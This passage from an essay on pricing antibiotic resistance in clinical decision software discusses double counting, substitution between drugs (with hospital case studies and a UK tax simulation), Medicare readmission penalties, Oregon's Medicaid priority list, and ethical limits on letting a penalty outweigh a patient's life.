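| Treating those people uses money that other patients needed | Price of displaced care | −0.0004 | −0.0002 |
| Other residents fall ill with resistant infections | Cap, through its shadow price | −0.0004 | −0.0002 |
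| The drug costs £2 more, which other patients needed | Price of displaced care | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| Total | | −0.0003 | +0.0003 |

Before the correction, the price of resistance came from a national total that included the patient's own next infection, the hospital bills and the harm to other residents. The software also counted each of these separately. Removing the double counting changes the recommendation from the narrow drug to the broad one.

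If a published price combines illness, deaths and hospital bills without a breakdown, the designer cannot subtract one part. It is then safer to keep the whole price and delete the other rows it covers.

### Separate harms that look like repeats

Two rows count the same harm twice only if the same person loses the same health in both. If a resistant infection keeps one patient in hospital for an extra week and that delays another patient's operation, both patients are worse off. A designer who deleted the row for displaced care because the extra week was already counted under resistance would leave out the second patient's loss.

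In the nursing home, that deletion would reduce the total harm counted from 0.0010 to 0.0008 QALYs. Another resident who would gain 0.0009 QALYs from the broad drug would then get it, although it would do more harm than good overall. The same error occurs if the designer relies on the home's limit in a month when the limit does not bind. The limit's shadow price is then zero, so the harm to other residents must be priced separately.

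Using attributable deaths can also leave out a real harm. The attributable count assumes that each resistant infection replaces a susceptible one. Some resistant infections may instead be additional, in which case all the deaths they cause belong in the price. If a share θ of resistant infections is additional, the relevant number of deaths, in millions, is roughly

$$1.14+\theta\,(4.71-1.14).$$

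At θ = 0.5 this gives 2.9 million deaths. If these deaths respond to antibiotic use as weakly as Singer and colleagues found for attributable deaths, the price per course rises from 0.0005 QALYs at θ = 0 to 0.0012 at θ = 0.5 and 0.0020 at θ = 1. If the narrow drug does no harm, the price passes the urinary patient's break-even price of 0.0013 when a little over half of resistant infections are additional. MRSA seems to cause additional infections, but the 2019 study found too little evidence to say whether resistant bacteria in general do.

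### Valuing new antibiotics

Health services face the same accounting problem when they decide how much to pay for a new antibiotic, except that they are mostly counting benefits. Macfarlane and colleagues list five, known as STEDI: spectrum, transmission, enablement, diversity and insurance. A narrow-spectrum drug spares other bacteria in the patient's body, and a quick cure limits transmission. Reliable antibiotics enable operations that would otherwise be too risky. A more diverse set of drugs spreads the pressure that breeds resistance, and a drug held in reserve is insurance against an outbreak that nothing else can treat.

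Spectrum and diversity are both credited with slowing resistance. They do so in different ways, so both effects can be real, but an assessor who credited each with the whole fall in resistant infections would count that fall twice.

England tried to value two new antibiotics, cefiderocol and ceftazidime-avibactam, so that the NHS could pay a fixed annual fee for each, no matter how little doctors used it. NICE expected *Framework for Value Assessment of New Antimicrobials* (Rothery, Woods and colleagues, 2018) to guide much of the work. *Assessing the value of new antimicrobials* (Woods, Kearns and Schmitt, 2025) describes how the researchers applied that framework. They modelled the health of everyone the drugs would affect over twenty years and converted NHS costs into lost QALYs once, at £20,000 per QALY. They left out the price of the drugs because the NHS would use the result to negotiate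 it.

With the assumptions NICE's committee preferred, the model estimated about 5,400 QALYs for cefiderocol and 3,700 for ceftazidime-avibactam. The committee then raised these to 16,200 and 8,800, partly to account for benefits it thought the model left out. At £20,000 per QALY, the increase for cefiderocol added £216 million to the maximum the NHS could justify paying.

Woods and colleagues object that several of the benefits NICE listed as additional were already in the model. For example, the model included growth in the number of resistant infections and allowed for faster growth than expected, which covers part of the insurance value. The committee then credited insurance separately. Woods and colleagues ran the evaluations, so they know what the model contained, but they also have an interest in defending it.

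But the model did leave out some benefits. The researchers thought it plausible that the drugs would make some other treatments possible, but gave this no value because they had no evidence of its size. The committee also believed that more patients would need the drugs than the model assumed, and had some data on the use of ceftazidime-avibactam to support this. The committee's increase therefore mixed benefits the model had left out with benefits it already included, and nobody can now separate them because the committee settled on a total by judgement.

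NICE has since replaced this kind of modelling with a points system based on clinical criteria. Woods and colleagues would prefer experts to estimate a few quantities, such as the number of patients and the benefit to each, and enter them in a simple public model. An overlap would be easier to find in that model than in the points system, because points for a drug's novelty or for unmet need do not correspond to any particular patient's health.

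## Substitution toward harms that carry no price

Leaving a harm out of the clinical objective can do as much damage as counting it twice. If software counts the harm one drug does to other people but ignores the harm from another, it will recommend the second drug more often, and the total harm can rise.

In an invented example, a hospital patient could take any of three antibiotics. All values are in hours of healthy life:

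| Drug | Benefit to patient | Harm to others | Score with no charges | Score with a charge on cephalosporins only | Score with all charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cephalosporin | 100 | 10 | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Carbapenem | 98 | 18 | 98 | 98 | 80 |
| Narrower drug | 94 | 3 | 94 | 94 | 91 |

With no charges, the software picks the cephalosporin, which is worth 90 hours after subtracting the harm to others. Charging only for cephalosporins makes it pick the carbapenem, which is worth 80 hours by the same measure. The outcome is ten hours worse, even though the cephalosporin charge was exactly right. With all three charges, the software picks the narrower drug.

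Published prices could cause a similar shift. Software that used Shrestha and colleagues' American figures, $8.70 for a course of cephalosporins and $2.70 for a course of carbapenems, would count every switch from a cephalosporin to a carbapenem as saving other people $6. A doctor who has learned to hold carbapenems in reserve might refuse to switch, but software that only maximizes a score would switch whenever doing so raised the score.

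### Squeezing the balloon

Such a shift occurred in the 1990s at a 500-bed hospital in Queens, New York. The hospital had a persistent outbreak of *Klebsiella*, a common cause of hospital infections, that produced an enzyme able to destroy most cephalosporins. In 1996 it began to require specialist approval for nearly all cephalosporin use, with exceptions such as meningitis and single doses before surgery. *Class Restriction of Cephalosporin Use to Control Total Cephalosporin Resistance* (Rahal, Urban and colleagues, 1998) compared 1996 with 1995.

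Cephalosporin use fell by 80.1%, and resistant *Klebsiella* fell by 44.0% across the hospital and by 87.5% in the surgical intensive care unit. But doctors turned to imipenem, a carbapenem, whose use rose from 197 to 474 grams a month, according to Muder's *Controlling Antibiotic Resistance* (1998). Imipenem-resistant *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, another dangerous hospital bacterium, became 68.7% more common. In an editorial that Muder quotes, J. P. Burke compared this to squeezing one end of a balloon and watching the other end bulge. Imipenem required approval throughout, but this did not prevent the shift.

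Rahal and colleagues still judged the policy a success, because other antibiotics could treat all but one of the imipenem-resistant strains. The counts give them some support. Resistant *Klebsiella* fell by 66 isolates, from 150 to 84, and a 68.7% rise in resistant *Pseudomonas* would exceed that drop only if the hospital had started with more than 96 isolates. But isolate counts are a poor measure of health, and Muder points out that the study did not report infection rates or deaths from infection.

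He also wanted to know how the use of other drugs, such as ciprofloxacin, had changed. Assuming that a day's treatment takes about three grams of a cephalosporin or two grams of imipenem, the hospital avoided roughly 1,480 days of cephalosporins a month and added roughly 140 days of imipenem, or 9% of the days avoided. Imipenem alone would cancel the benefit only if a day of it did about eleven times as much harm as a day of a cephalosporin. On the other 91% of the avoided days, patients received different antibiotics or none, and those antibiotics could have done more harm than the added imipenem.

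A comparison of two years at one hospital also cannot show that the restriction caused either change. Infection control was the same in both years, which rules out one other explanation, but the outbreak might have faded anyway. *Surveillance and Correlation of Antimicrobial Usage and Resistance of Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a nine-year study of another hospital, provides some support for the link between imipenem and resistant *Pseudomonas*. Carbapenem resistance in this species closely followed carbapenem use there, with a lag of one quarter.

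### When the balloon does not bulge

By contrast, *An evaluation of piperacillin-tazobactam antimicrobial stewardship intervention* (Geneva, Medugbon and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which a hospital in Syracuse, New York, discouraged the broad-spectrum drug piperacillin-tazobactam and steered doctors to two cephalosporins, cefepime and ceftriaxone. Between 2022 and 2024, use of piperacillin-tazobactam fell by 122 days of treatment per 1,000 patient-days, while cefepime rose by 53 and ceftriaxone by 56. The two replacements therefore offset about 89% of the reduction.

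The share of *Pseudomonas* that cefepime could treat rose from 82% in 2022 to 96% in 2025, even though heavier use of the drug might have been expected to breed resistance. Geneva and colleagues suggest that the same mutations protect these bacteria from both cefepime and piperacillin-tazobactam, and that piperacillin-tazobactam had been the main cause of the resistance. If so, a price based only on resistance to piperacillin-tazobactam would understate how much harm each avoided course prevented.

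Other factors may have contributed to the recovery. The hospital also raised doses and lengthened infusions, which could have slowed resistance. In 2021, when doctors used piperacillin-tazobactam just as heavily, it could treat 95% of *Pseudomonas*, so part of the recovery may have been the end of a temporary rise in resistance.

*E. coli* showed a smaller change in the wrong direction, with the share resistant to ceftriaxone rising from 11% in 2022 to 16% in 2024, then falling to 14%. The association with ceftriaxone use rests on only four pairs of years and could be due to chance. If we take it at face value and apply the 2022 and 2025 resistance rates to the number of isolates in 2025, the hospital had about 27 fewer *Pseudomonas* and 8 fewer *Enterobacter* isolates resistant to piperacillin-tazobactam than at 2022 rates, and about 11 more *E. coli* isolates resistant to ceftriaxone. On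 those figures, the policy reduced total harm if these infections are about equally harmful.

Restricting several drugs together leaves doctors fewer unrestricted drugs to switch to. *Impact of an antimicrobial stewardship programme on antimicrobial utilization* describes a hospital in Qatar where restricted antibiotics were stopped automatically after 48 hours unless a specialist approved them. Over the three years of the programme, *Pseudomonas* became less resistant to three of the main broad-spectrum drugs. *Antimicrobial stewardship*, a review that calls substitution the major drawback of restrictions, also cites a survey of 22 institutions, which found less carbapenem-resistant *Pseudomonas* at those that restricted carbapenems. Restricting the drug that doctors would otherwise switch to may therefore do more good than restricting the one they use most.

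### The best price for one harm when another has none

A designer sometimes has to set a charge for one drug but not for another, perhaps because nobody has estimated the second drug's harm or because the software does not control its use. The right charge for the first drug is then usually below the harm it does.

Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the harm to others from a course of each drug, and let *s* be the share of avoided courses of drug 1 that patients replace with drug 2. Suppose the software charges *t* for drug 1, and a slight increase leads one more patient to go without it. She was on the margin, so drug 1 was worth only *t* more to her than her next-best option. Other people avoid a harm of *w*₁, but with probability *s* she takes drug 2 and they suffer *w*₂. Raising the charge therefore improves total health until

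$$t^{*}=w_1-s\,w_2.$$

If *w*₁ is 10 hours, *w*₂ is 8 hours and *s* is 0.7, the best charge is 10 − 0.7 × 8 = 4.4 hours, less than half the harm that drug 1 does.

Charging the full 10 hours in this case would be worse than charging nothing. Suppose the gains from drug 1 over the next-best option are spread evenly from 0 to 20 hours among 100 patients. At a charge of 10, the 28 patients who would gain between 4.4 and 10 hours wrongly go without it, for a loss of about 78 hours. With no charge, the 22 patients who gain less than 4.4 hours wrongly get it, for a loss of about 48 hours.

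The charge is negative when *s* × *w*₂ is larger than *w*₁. With *s* at 0.7, that happens once drug 2 does more than 14.3 hours of harm. At 20 hours the best charge is −4, so the software should add four hours to drug 1's score even though drug 1 harms other people. The charge can't be negative if drug 2 is no more harmful than drug 1, because *s* cannot exceed 1.

In the urinary infection example, everyone takes either the broad drug or the narrow one, so *s* is 1 and the best charge on the broad drug is the difference between the two drugs' harms, which is the penalty the example has used from the start.

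Even a rough price for the second drug helps. If the software charges *t*₂ for it, the best charge for the first becomes

$$t_1^{*}=w_1-s\,(w_2-t_2).$$

With a charge of 5 hours on drug 2, which is still too low, the best charge on drug 1 rises from 4.4 to 7.9 hours. With the correct charge of 8 hours on drug 2, the best charge on drug 1 rises to the full 10, and the designer no longer needs to know *s*, which is hard to estimate.

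### A tax designed to move prescribing

A charge can also be intended to cause substitution. Bokhari, Mariuzzo and Yan (2024), in *Antibacterial resistance and the cost of affecting demand*, simulated taxes on antibiotics in the UK, where family doctors' practices have a drug budget and so may respond to prices. They used monthly pharmacy sales from 2003 to 2013 to estimate how demand for 18 common oral antibiotics shifts when prices change. They then applied a 20% tax to the broad-spectrum drugs whose use health officials most want to reduce (cephalosporins, quinolones and co-amoxiclav).

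| Drugs | Change in use |
|---|---|
| Taxed broad-spectrum drugs | −37.7% |
| Other broad-spectrum drugs | +2.6% |
| Narrow-spectrum drugs | +3.6% |
| All 18 drugs | −2.3% |

Total use barely falls, mainly because the taxed drugs make up only about an eighth of the market. In the simulation, at average market shares, about 30% of the avoided use shifts to narrow-spectrum drugs and 25% to other broad-spectrum drugs, while 45% is not replaced by any of the 18 drugs. These results do not support the claim in Medical Xpress' *Tax on antibiotics could help tackle threat of drug resistance, says study* (2024), a university press release, that most patients would switch to narrow-spectrum drugs.

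In the model, that 45% combines patients who take no antibiotic with users of 26 other oral antibiotics, which doctors are supposed to prescribe more sparingly. If some patients switched to those drugs, the simulation would record a fall in antibiotic use even though the harm to others might have increased.

The estimate of *s* also depends on the version of the study. In an earlier draft by Bokhari, Mariuzzo and Yan (2019), a per-unit tax on all broad-spectrum drugs cut their use by 28.1% and raised narrow-spectrum use by 43.8%. At 2012 market shares, narrow-spectrum drugs would have gained at least as much use as broad-spectrum drugs lost. In the 2024 version, a 20% tax on all broad-spectrum drugs shifts only about 30% of the avoided use to narrow-spectrum drugs. The difference between the two taxes is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

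Bokhari and colleagues did not model the long-term benefit of slower resistance, but they estimated the short-term cost of the targeted tax at £118 a year per 1,000 inhabitants, including extra laboratory tests. This is roughly £3 in 2003 prices for each week-long course of a taxed drug avoided. The American estimate of harm to others, $13 per course, is about £10. If 45% of the avoided courses were not replaced, the tax would save other people about £4.50 per avoided course, even if every replacement did as much harm as the original drug. On these figures the tax would probably be worthwhile, though inflation since 2003 narrows the margin.

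A tax on every antibiotic can shift prescribing toward more harmful drugs if it isn't based on the harm each drug does. In the same simulations, a 20% tax on all antibiotics cut narrow-spectrum use by 19.0% but broad-spectrum use by only 7.2%. The tax was a percentage of the drug's price, and narrow-spectrum drugs cost more per day on average, so they were taxed more. Putting some price on every drug isn't enough to prevent substitution, since doctors in TREAT's trial moved from cephalosporins to quinolones even though the program charged for both.

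### Readmission penalties and deaths after discharge

A Medicare penalty may have moved harm onto American hospitals' own patients. Since October 2012, Medicare has cut payments to hospitals where unusually many patients return within 30 days of discharge. As *Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* explains, the penalty first applied to patients with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. It could reach 1% of a hospital's Medicare inpatient payments at first, and 3% from the 2015 financial year.

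Medicare also rewards hospitals for keeping patients alive, but much less directly. According to *Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs*, mortality shares a separate pool of 2% of payments with other measures, such as patient satisfaction and spending. A hospital can therefore lose more money through readmissions than through deaths, although a death is far worse for the patient.

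Discouraging readmissions could lead hospitals to turn away discharged patients who need to come back. The formula for a partial price shows that this harm could outweigh the benefit even if such cases are rare. Suppose an avoided readmission frees care worth 0.1 QALYs to other patients, and an extra death loses five QALYs. Discouraging readmissions then does more harm than good if more than one in fifty avoided readmissions leads to a death.

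*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality* found no evidence that the programme had increased mortality among Medicare patients from 2006 to 2014. Deaths within 30 days after discharge rose for heart failure and pneumonia, but they had been rising before the government announced the programme, and the trend did not steepen at the announcement or when penalties began. Deaths in hospital fell for all three conditions studied.

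*Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* reported less reassuring results. Mortality rose among white patients during the penalty period. Among black patients with pneumonia, mortality fell 3.7 percentage points below projections at hospitals that were not penalized, but did not fall below projections at penalized hospitals. For white patients with pneumonia, mortality was close to projections at both kinds of hospital. The penalties might have prevented an improvement among black patients, but hospitals with many readmissions probably differed from the others in ways that also affect survival.

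An earlier report, *National Patterns of Risk-Standardized Mortality and Readmission After Hospitalization*, found a 0.2-point rise in heart failure mortality over three years, while mortality from the other two conditions fell or held steady. It also cites research finding that, among hospitals with high readmission rates, those that readmitted more heart failure patients had fewer deaths. One would expect this pattern if some readmissions save lives, but it does not show that the penalties prevented those readmissions.

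The dispute was still open in 2023, according to *Unplanned 30-day readmissions, comorbidity and impact on one-year mortality*. It is hard to settle because the programme covered hospitals across the country at once, and because admitting fewer mildly ill patients would raise the average death rate even if nobody received worse care. The case for harm is strongest in heart failure, and the lack of any change in trend is good evidence against a large effect.

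### Looking for the missing prices

Before adding a charge, a designer can list the options to which use might move and the main harm from each. For a hospital that plans to charge for cephalosporins, the list might begin like this:

| Where use might move | Harm that may have no price | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Carbapenems | Resistance in *Pseudomonas*, loss of a last-line drug | Carbapenem days, resistant *Pseudomonas* |
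| Quinolones | Resistant *E. coli* in people who never took the drug | Quinolone days, urine cultures from the surrounding area |
| Piperacillin-tazobactam | Resistance in *Pseudomonas* and *Enterobacter* | Days of use, resistance in both species |
| No antibiotic | Untreated infection, spread to others | Return visits, deaths after discharge |

A price based only on resistant infections leaves out other harms of antibiotic use, such as infection with *Clostridioides difficile*. This bacterium causes severe diarrhoea when antibiotics disrupt the normal bacteria of the gut, and it spreads between patients. At one centre described in *Antimicrobial stewardship*, a set of measures cut the use of targeted antibiotics by 41%, and these infections then fell by 71% over five years.

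The hospital should monitor drug use first, because it changes long before resistance does. In Syracuse, piperacillin-tazobactam use fell by more than half in 2023, but *Pseudomonas* susceptibility did not recover until 2025. Pharmacy records provide an early estimate of *s*. If cephalosporin courses fall by 100 a month and carbapenem courses rise by 30 more than in similar hospitals without the charge, *s* is about 0.3. The designer can then lower the cephalosporin charge or set one for carbapenems.

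Monitoring only the drugs that a policy targets would miss a shift to other drugs. *Implementation of an Automated Antibiotic Time-out at a Comprehensive Cancer Center* describes a system that emailed doctors on the fifth day of treatment with certain broad-spectrum drugs. Patients spent less time on several of those drugs, and total antibiotic use fell. But the use of piperacillin-tazobactam and ceftazidime rose significantly. The hospital could see this only because it had tracked each drug separately.

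## When the penalty outweighs the patient's life

A patient with a mild infection usually loses little when a penalty for harm to others changes her treatment, but a patient with a dangerous infection could die. In the invented examples, the broad drug's extra coverage is worth 0.0013 QALYs in the bladder infection and 0.24 QALYs in the bloodstream infection, where it prevents 1.2 deaths per hundred patients. Software that charges the broad drug for its extra harm to others would make these choices:

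| Charge on the broad drug, in QALYs | Bladder infection | Bloodstream infection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00026 (the American $13) | Broad drug | Broad drug |
| 0.01 (TREAT's €499) | Narrow drug | Broad drug |
| 0.3 (invented) | Narrow drug | Narrow drug |

Any charge between 0.0013 and 0.24 gives the same result as the middle row, so a hospital can misjudge the harm badly and still treat the bloodstream patient correctly. Even TREAT's charge would have to be 24 times larger before she was denied the broad drug. If the true harm is 0.01 QALYs, then under a charge of 0.3 a hundred bloodstream patients would lose 24 QALYs in total to save other people one.

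### How a charge becomes that large

A mistake in units is enough to make the penalty outweigh the patient's life. A harm of 0.001 QALYs equals 0.365 days of full health. If an economist supplies the figure in days and an engineer enters it as years, the penalty becomes 0.365 QALYs and the patient with the bloodstream infection gets the narrow drug. Entering $13 as 13 QALYs would be a bigger mistake but easier to catch, because the software would stop recommending antibiotics. With a penalty of 0.365 QALYs, it would still recommend an antibiotic for every patient, and the low use of broad-spectrum drugs might look like a success.

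Even a small charge can outweigh a life if the software undervalues the patient's benefit. Suppose most patients in a hospital's records had bladder infections, and the designer used their average loss from a failed first drug, 0.011 QALYs, for every patient. The software would then value the broad drug's benefit to the bloodstream patient at 0.0013 QALYs instead of 0.24, and a charge of 0.002 would deny her the drug. An objective that scores only coverage, like the rules with a weight ω, has a similar flaw.

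Adding several charges together, especially overlapping ones, makes any of these errors worse. But a large charge can be correct. In the invented intensive care unit, the charge for using the last free bed was 0.48 QALYs because another patient would almost certainly need it.

### Oregon's first list

In 1990, Oregon tried a formula that weighed life-saving treatment against cheaper care. Bodenheimer (1997) explains in *The Oregon Health Plan* that the state wanted to bring more people into Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A commission would rank treatments by importance, and legislators would decide how far down the list the state could afford to go.

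The commission first ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness. The ranking put dental caps at about the same level as surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb that can cause fatal bleeding (Baron and Ubel, 2001, *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*). The commissioners thought this was wrong and never sent the list to the legislature.

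Cost-effectiveness can produce such a result even when the data are correct. In an example from Baron and Ubel, one treatment costs $100 and yields 0.01 QALYs, while another costs $10,000 and yields one QALY. Both cost $10,000 per QALY, so they rank equally. Net health benefit doesn't separate them either, since both are worth funding if the shadow price of the budget is $50,000 per QALY, and neither is if it is $8,000.

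The Oregon Health Services Commission then ranked whole categories of care. Its *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) lists seventeen, starting with treatments that prevent death from an acute illness and lead to full recovery, such as removing an inflamed appendix. Treatments that barely improve quality of life come last. Within each category, the commissioners ranked treatments by how much better off patients would be five years later with treatment than without it. They considered cost only in the next step, when they moved items that still seemed out of place.

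The final order depended heavily on the commissioners' judgement. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to a review for the US Congress, says the calculated benefit had little influence on the order. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* reports that a new formula, adopted in 2008, required hand adjustments to fewer than 5% of items, compared with over 70% under the previous method.

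Researchers disagree about why the first list failed. Some blamed poor data. David Hadorn, a doctor whose classification of treatments the commission had considered, argued that cost-effectiveness was at fault because it ignores the "rule of rescue", people's wish to save lives in immediate danger first. Baron and Ubel suspected that people pay less attention to cost when they look at a finished list. They asked 70 people to rate sixteen treatments with the costs shown, then gave each person a ranking based on those ratings. Forty-seven wanted to change their ranking, and they tended to move expensive, highly beneficial treatments up. The tendency was weak, with an average correlation of about 0.1, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

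Baron and Ubel also suggest that people exaggerate how bad minor conditions are when they rate them on a scale from death to perfect health, and this suggestion matters more for a price of resistance. In one survey, respondents gave a harmless cyst on the hand an average score of 92 out of 100, which makes it about a twelfth as bad as death. On the Californian scale that Oregon adapted, wearing glasses for a year took away about a tenth of a healthy year, so ten people wearing glasses for a year would together lose about as much as one person who was dead for that year. A price that adds up many mild resistant infections could be far too high for the same reason.

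Oregon's ranking lasted for decades but is now ending. The Oregon Health Authority says the federal government requires the state to phase out the waiver that allowed it by 1 January 2027. In January 2026, federal officials confirmed that Oregon can no longer deny coverage because of a treatment's position on the list.

### Whether small losses can outweigh a life

People who judge decisions by their total benefit count a QALY equally whoever loses it. They would call a penalty of 0.3 QALYs wrong only if the harm is smaller than that. If the broad drug really did 0.3 QALYs of extra harm per course, a hundred bloodstream patients given the narrow drug instead would lose 24 QALYs, but other people would be spared a loss of 30, so on this view the software should recommend the narrow drug.

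Millar, in *Constraining the use of antibiotics*, rejects this kind of addition. He applies the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's contractualism, in which an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Scanlon does not allow many small benefits to justify a serious harm to one person. Spread over a million people, 0.3 QALYs is less than ten seconds of health each. The bloodstream patient could reasonably refuse an extra 1.2% risk of death to give others so small a benefit.

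The same principle makes Millar stricter about mild infections than someone who adds up benefits. If 41,000 bladder patients took the broad drug, they would gain about 53 QALYs in total. At the American rate of one death per 41,000 courses, another person would die and lose perhaps ten QALYs. The total favors the broad drug, but each patient gains only eleven hours of health, which doesn't compare with a death. Millar would not use antibiotics for such small gains when resistance will kill somebody, and he sees no need to estimate how many people it will kill. For an uncomplicated bladder infection, he accepts a first drug that fails fairly often, as long as doctors can still cure the patient with another.

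People put strangers at a tiny risk of death whenever they drive to the cinema, and few would call that wrong. This is one difficulty for Millar, who himself uses everyday risks to decide how much danger a patient should accept from going without an antibiotic. He could reply that a prescribing policy covers millions of courses and will certainly kill someone, but letting people drive will certainly kill someone too.

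Limited aggregation is a compromise that adds up losses to different people only when each loss is serious enough to compare with the largest loss on the other side. Suppose 0.25 of the 0.3 QALYs came from mild illness and 0.05 from deaths. The bloodstream patient, whose own life is at risk, would face a penalty of only 0.05 and get the broad drug, while the bladder patient would face the full 0.3. To apply this rule, a designer would have to break the penalty down by how badly each person is harmed and decide when a loss is too small to count.

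### When the other loss is also a death

In practice, resistance kills a few people and leaves most unharmed, rather than taking ten seconds from everybody. If each person who dies loses ten healthy years, a harm of 0.3 QALYs could mean a 3% chance that the course kills someone else, compared with a 1.2% chance that the narrow drug kills the patient. Scanlon lets the number of people harmed break ties between comparable harms, so a contractualist cannot dismiss those deaths as small losses.

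A defender of the patient might compare each person's risk before anyone knows who will fall ill. Spread evenly over a million people, a 3% chance of one death gives each person a 1 in 33 million chance of dying, while the patient's chance is 1 in 83. But a policy that killed strangers at random could pass this test with almost any number of deaths if the population were large enough. Counting the eventual deaths gives the opposite answer, with three among strangers for every 1.2 among patients.

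By the available estimates, this conflict is less severe for a patient known to have a bloodstream infection. The extra 1.2% risk she would face on the narrow drug is nearly 500 times the estimated chance in the United States that an antibiotic course kills someone else, and about 50 times the estimated chance in Thailand. Neither estimate fully includes the harm from losing last-line drugs, which could be much more serious.

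Most patients who might need the broader drug are less certain to benefit from it. Lambregts, Rump and colleagues (2021), in *Antimicrobial guidelines in clinical practice*, describe a Dutch hospital that was deciding whether to give carbapenems to everyone with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Laboratories found Gram-negative bacteria, the group that includes *E. coli*, in the blood of 6.7% of such patients, and 8.8% of these infections resisted the usual treatment. The hospital would therefore have to treat

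$$\frac{1}{0.067\times0.088}\approx170$$

patients with a carbapenem to treat one more effectively. The true number is lower, because some severe infections do not show up in the blood.

If a wrong first drug again adds ten percentage points to the risk of death, the change would save one life for every 1,700 patients. That still exceeds the Thai estimate of one death per 4,100 courses, but a modest error in either figure could reverse the answer. Although sepsis is extremely dangerous, the average patient would gain only about 0.012 QALYs from the broader drug, slightly more than TREAT's penalty of 0.01.

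Two of TREAT's designers have argued that future patients have a right not to be harmed, and that doctors must protect it because nobody yet knows who those patients will be. They would still give resistance less weight when the present patient is very ill. A discount rate does not do this, because it lowers the penalty by the same proportion for mild and severe infections. This leaves a hard question, because a future patient with a resistant bloodstream infection will be just as ill and, by then, just as identifiable to her doctor.

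Modlin (2024), in *How to Mitigate Community Harms of Antibacterial Resistance With Patient-Centered Care*, objects that both total-benefit and contractualist reasoning undervalue a doctor's special duty to the patient. She would rather count what unnecessary antibiotics do to the person who takes them. In her example, 7% of hospital patients with COVID-19 also have a bacterial infection. She scores treating such an infection at +100, missing it at −150, giving an unnecessary antibiotic at −20 and correctly withholding one at +5. The expected scores are

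$$0.07\times100-0.93\times20=-11.6$$

with an antibiotic and

$$-0.07\times150+0.93\times5\approx-5.9$$

without one. Withholding the drug is better for the patient herself, so the doctor does not need to consider anyone else.

The result depends on Modlin's scores, which she admits are subjective, and reverses once the chance of a bacterial infection exceeds about 9%. Her approach could prevent many needless prescriptions without using a penalty weight, but it doesn't help when the broader drug is better for the patient, as in both running examples.

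### Charging less when the patient is very ill

Suppose a hospital's software mistakenly uses a charge of 0.3 QALYs and nobody has noticed. As TREAT's designers suggested, the hospital could apply the full charge to patients whose risk of death is below 1% and a tenth of it to those whose risk is above 10%. The charge for the bloodstream patient would then be 0.03 QALYs, so that patient would get the broad drug, while the bladder patient would still get the narrow one.

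An objective measured in QALYs already gives more weight to patients with more to lose, so if the charge is correct, reducing it would favor very ill patients a second time. In the Dutch hospital, the average gain from a carbapenem was about 0.012 QALYs. If each course did 0.02 QALYs of extra harm to others, the usual treatment would be better. But if the charge were reduced to a tenth of that harm, the software would recommend carbapenems for everybody with suspected sepsis. Lambregts and colleagues estimate that the Netherlands has 13,000 sepsis patients a year, so applying the reduced charge to all of them would lose about 107 QALYs annually.

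Doctors use last-resort drugs mainly for severe infections, so exempting those infections from the penalty could remove it from much of the use where it is most needed. The hospital could limit the exemption to patients likely to have a resistant infection, but this would exempt them for their expected benefit, which a correct QALY objective already measures.

Broad categories of severity also hide differences between patients. *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992), from the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, said that the main problem in using Oregon's list for individuals was that one entry could include patients with very good prospects and patients with very poor ones. It also warned that doctors could game the list. Bodenheimer found that some did, by choosing a diagnosis that Medicaid covered when the patient's real illness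 was not covered. Doctors could similarly describe an infection as more severe than it is to avoid a charge.

### A ceiling on the total charge

The hospital could instead limit the sum of all charges to, say, 0.02 QALYs per course. The mistaken charge of 0.3 would fall to 0.02, far below the bloodstream patient's gain of 0.24, and she would get the broad drug. The bladder patient would still get the narrow one. The limit protects patients from overlapping charges and unit errors even if no one detects them.

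The Oregon Health Authority's 2008 formula similarly limits the weight given to effects on other people, though it counts them as a reason to provide treatment. A treatment can score up to ten points for its effect on the patient's healthy life, but no more than five for its effects on others, however much harm the untreated disease might do to a city. Schizophrenia treatment scored 3,600 in total, a quarter of which came from its effects on other people.

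A ceiling on the charge has the same drawback when the true harm is above it. If a carbapenem does 0.05 QALYs of harm to others and a cephalosporin does 0.02, software with a ceiling of 0.02 charges both the same amount. It will then recommend whichever is better for the patient, even if only slightly, so the ceiling could increase the use of last-resort drugs.

Capping the penalty at a share of the patient's own gain would not work either. If the penalty on the broad drug could never exceed half of what she gains from it, the calculation would always favor the broad drug.

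### Using the charge only to break near-ties

Another rule is to find the best option for the patient, keep every option within a small margin of it, and choose the one of these that does the least harm to others. With a margin of 0.002 QALYs, the bladder patient gets the narrow drug because she loses only 0.0013. The narrow drug is 0.24 QALYs worse for the bloodstream patient, so the software rejects it before comparing harms to others. The mistaken charge of 0.3 makes no difference because this rule uses the charges only to rank the drugs by harm to others. Oregon used cost similarly, as a tie-breaker, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*.

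With two drugs, however, the margin has the same effect as a fixed charge of 0.002 QALYs, because the software recommends the broad drug whenever it gains the patient more than that. If the drug's true harm to others is 0.00026 QALYs, the bladder patient gives up 0.0013 QALYs to prevent a fifth as much harm. And a patient who gains 0.003 QALYs will get the broad drug even if the harm to others is ten times that gain. The hospital still has to choose a number, although it can choose a small one for safety.

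### A limit on the added risk of death

A more direct safeguard is to stop the charge from changing a recommendation when that would raise the patient's risk of death by more than a set limit. Millar suggests looking to the guidelines of the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace safety regulator, for this limit. Under these guidelines, a one in 10,000 risk of death is tolerable if it is imposed on a person, and a one in 1,000 risk is tolerable if the person consents. The narrow drug would add 120 deaths per 10,000 patients with bloodstream infections, which exceeds both limits, so the software would have to recommend the broad drug however large the charge. For the bladder infection, the added risk is close to zero, so the charge can still change the recommendation.

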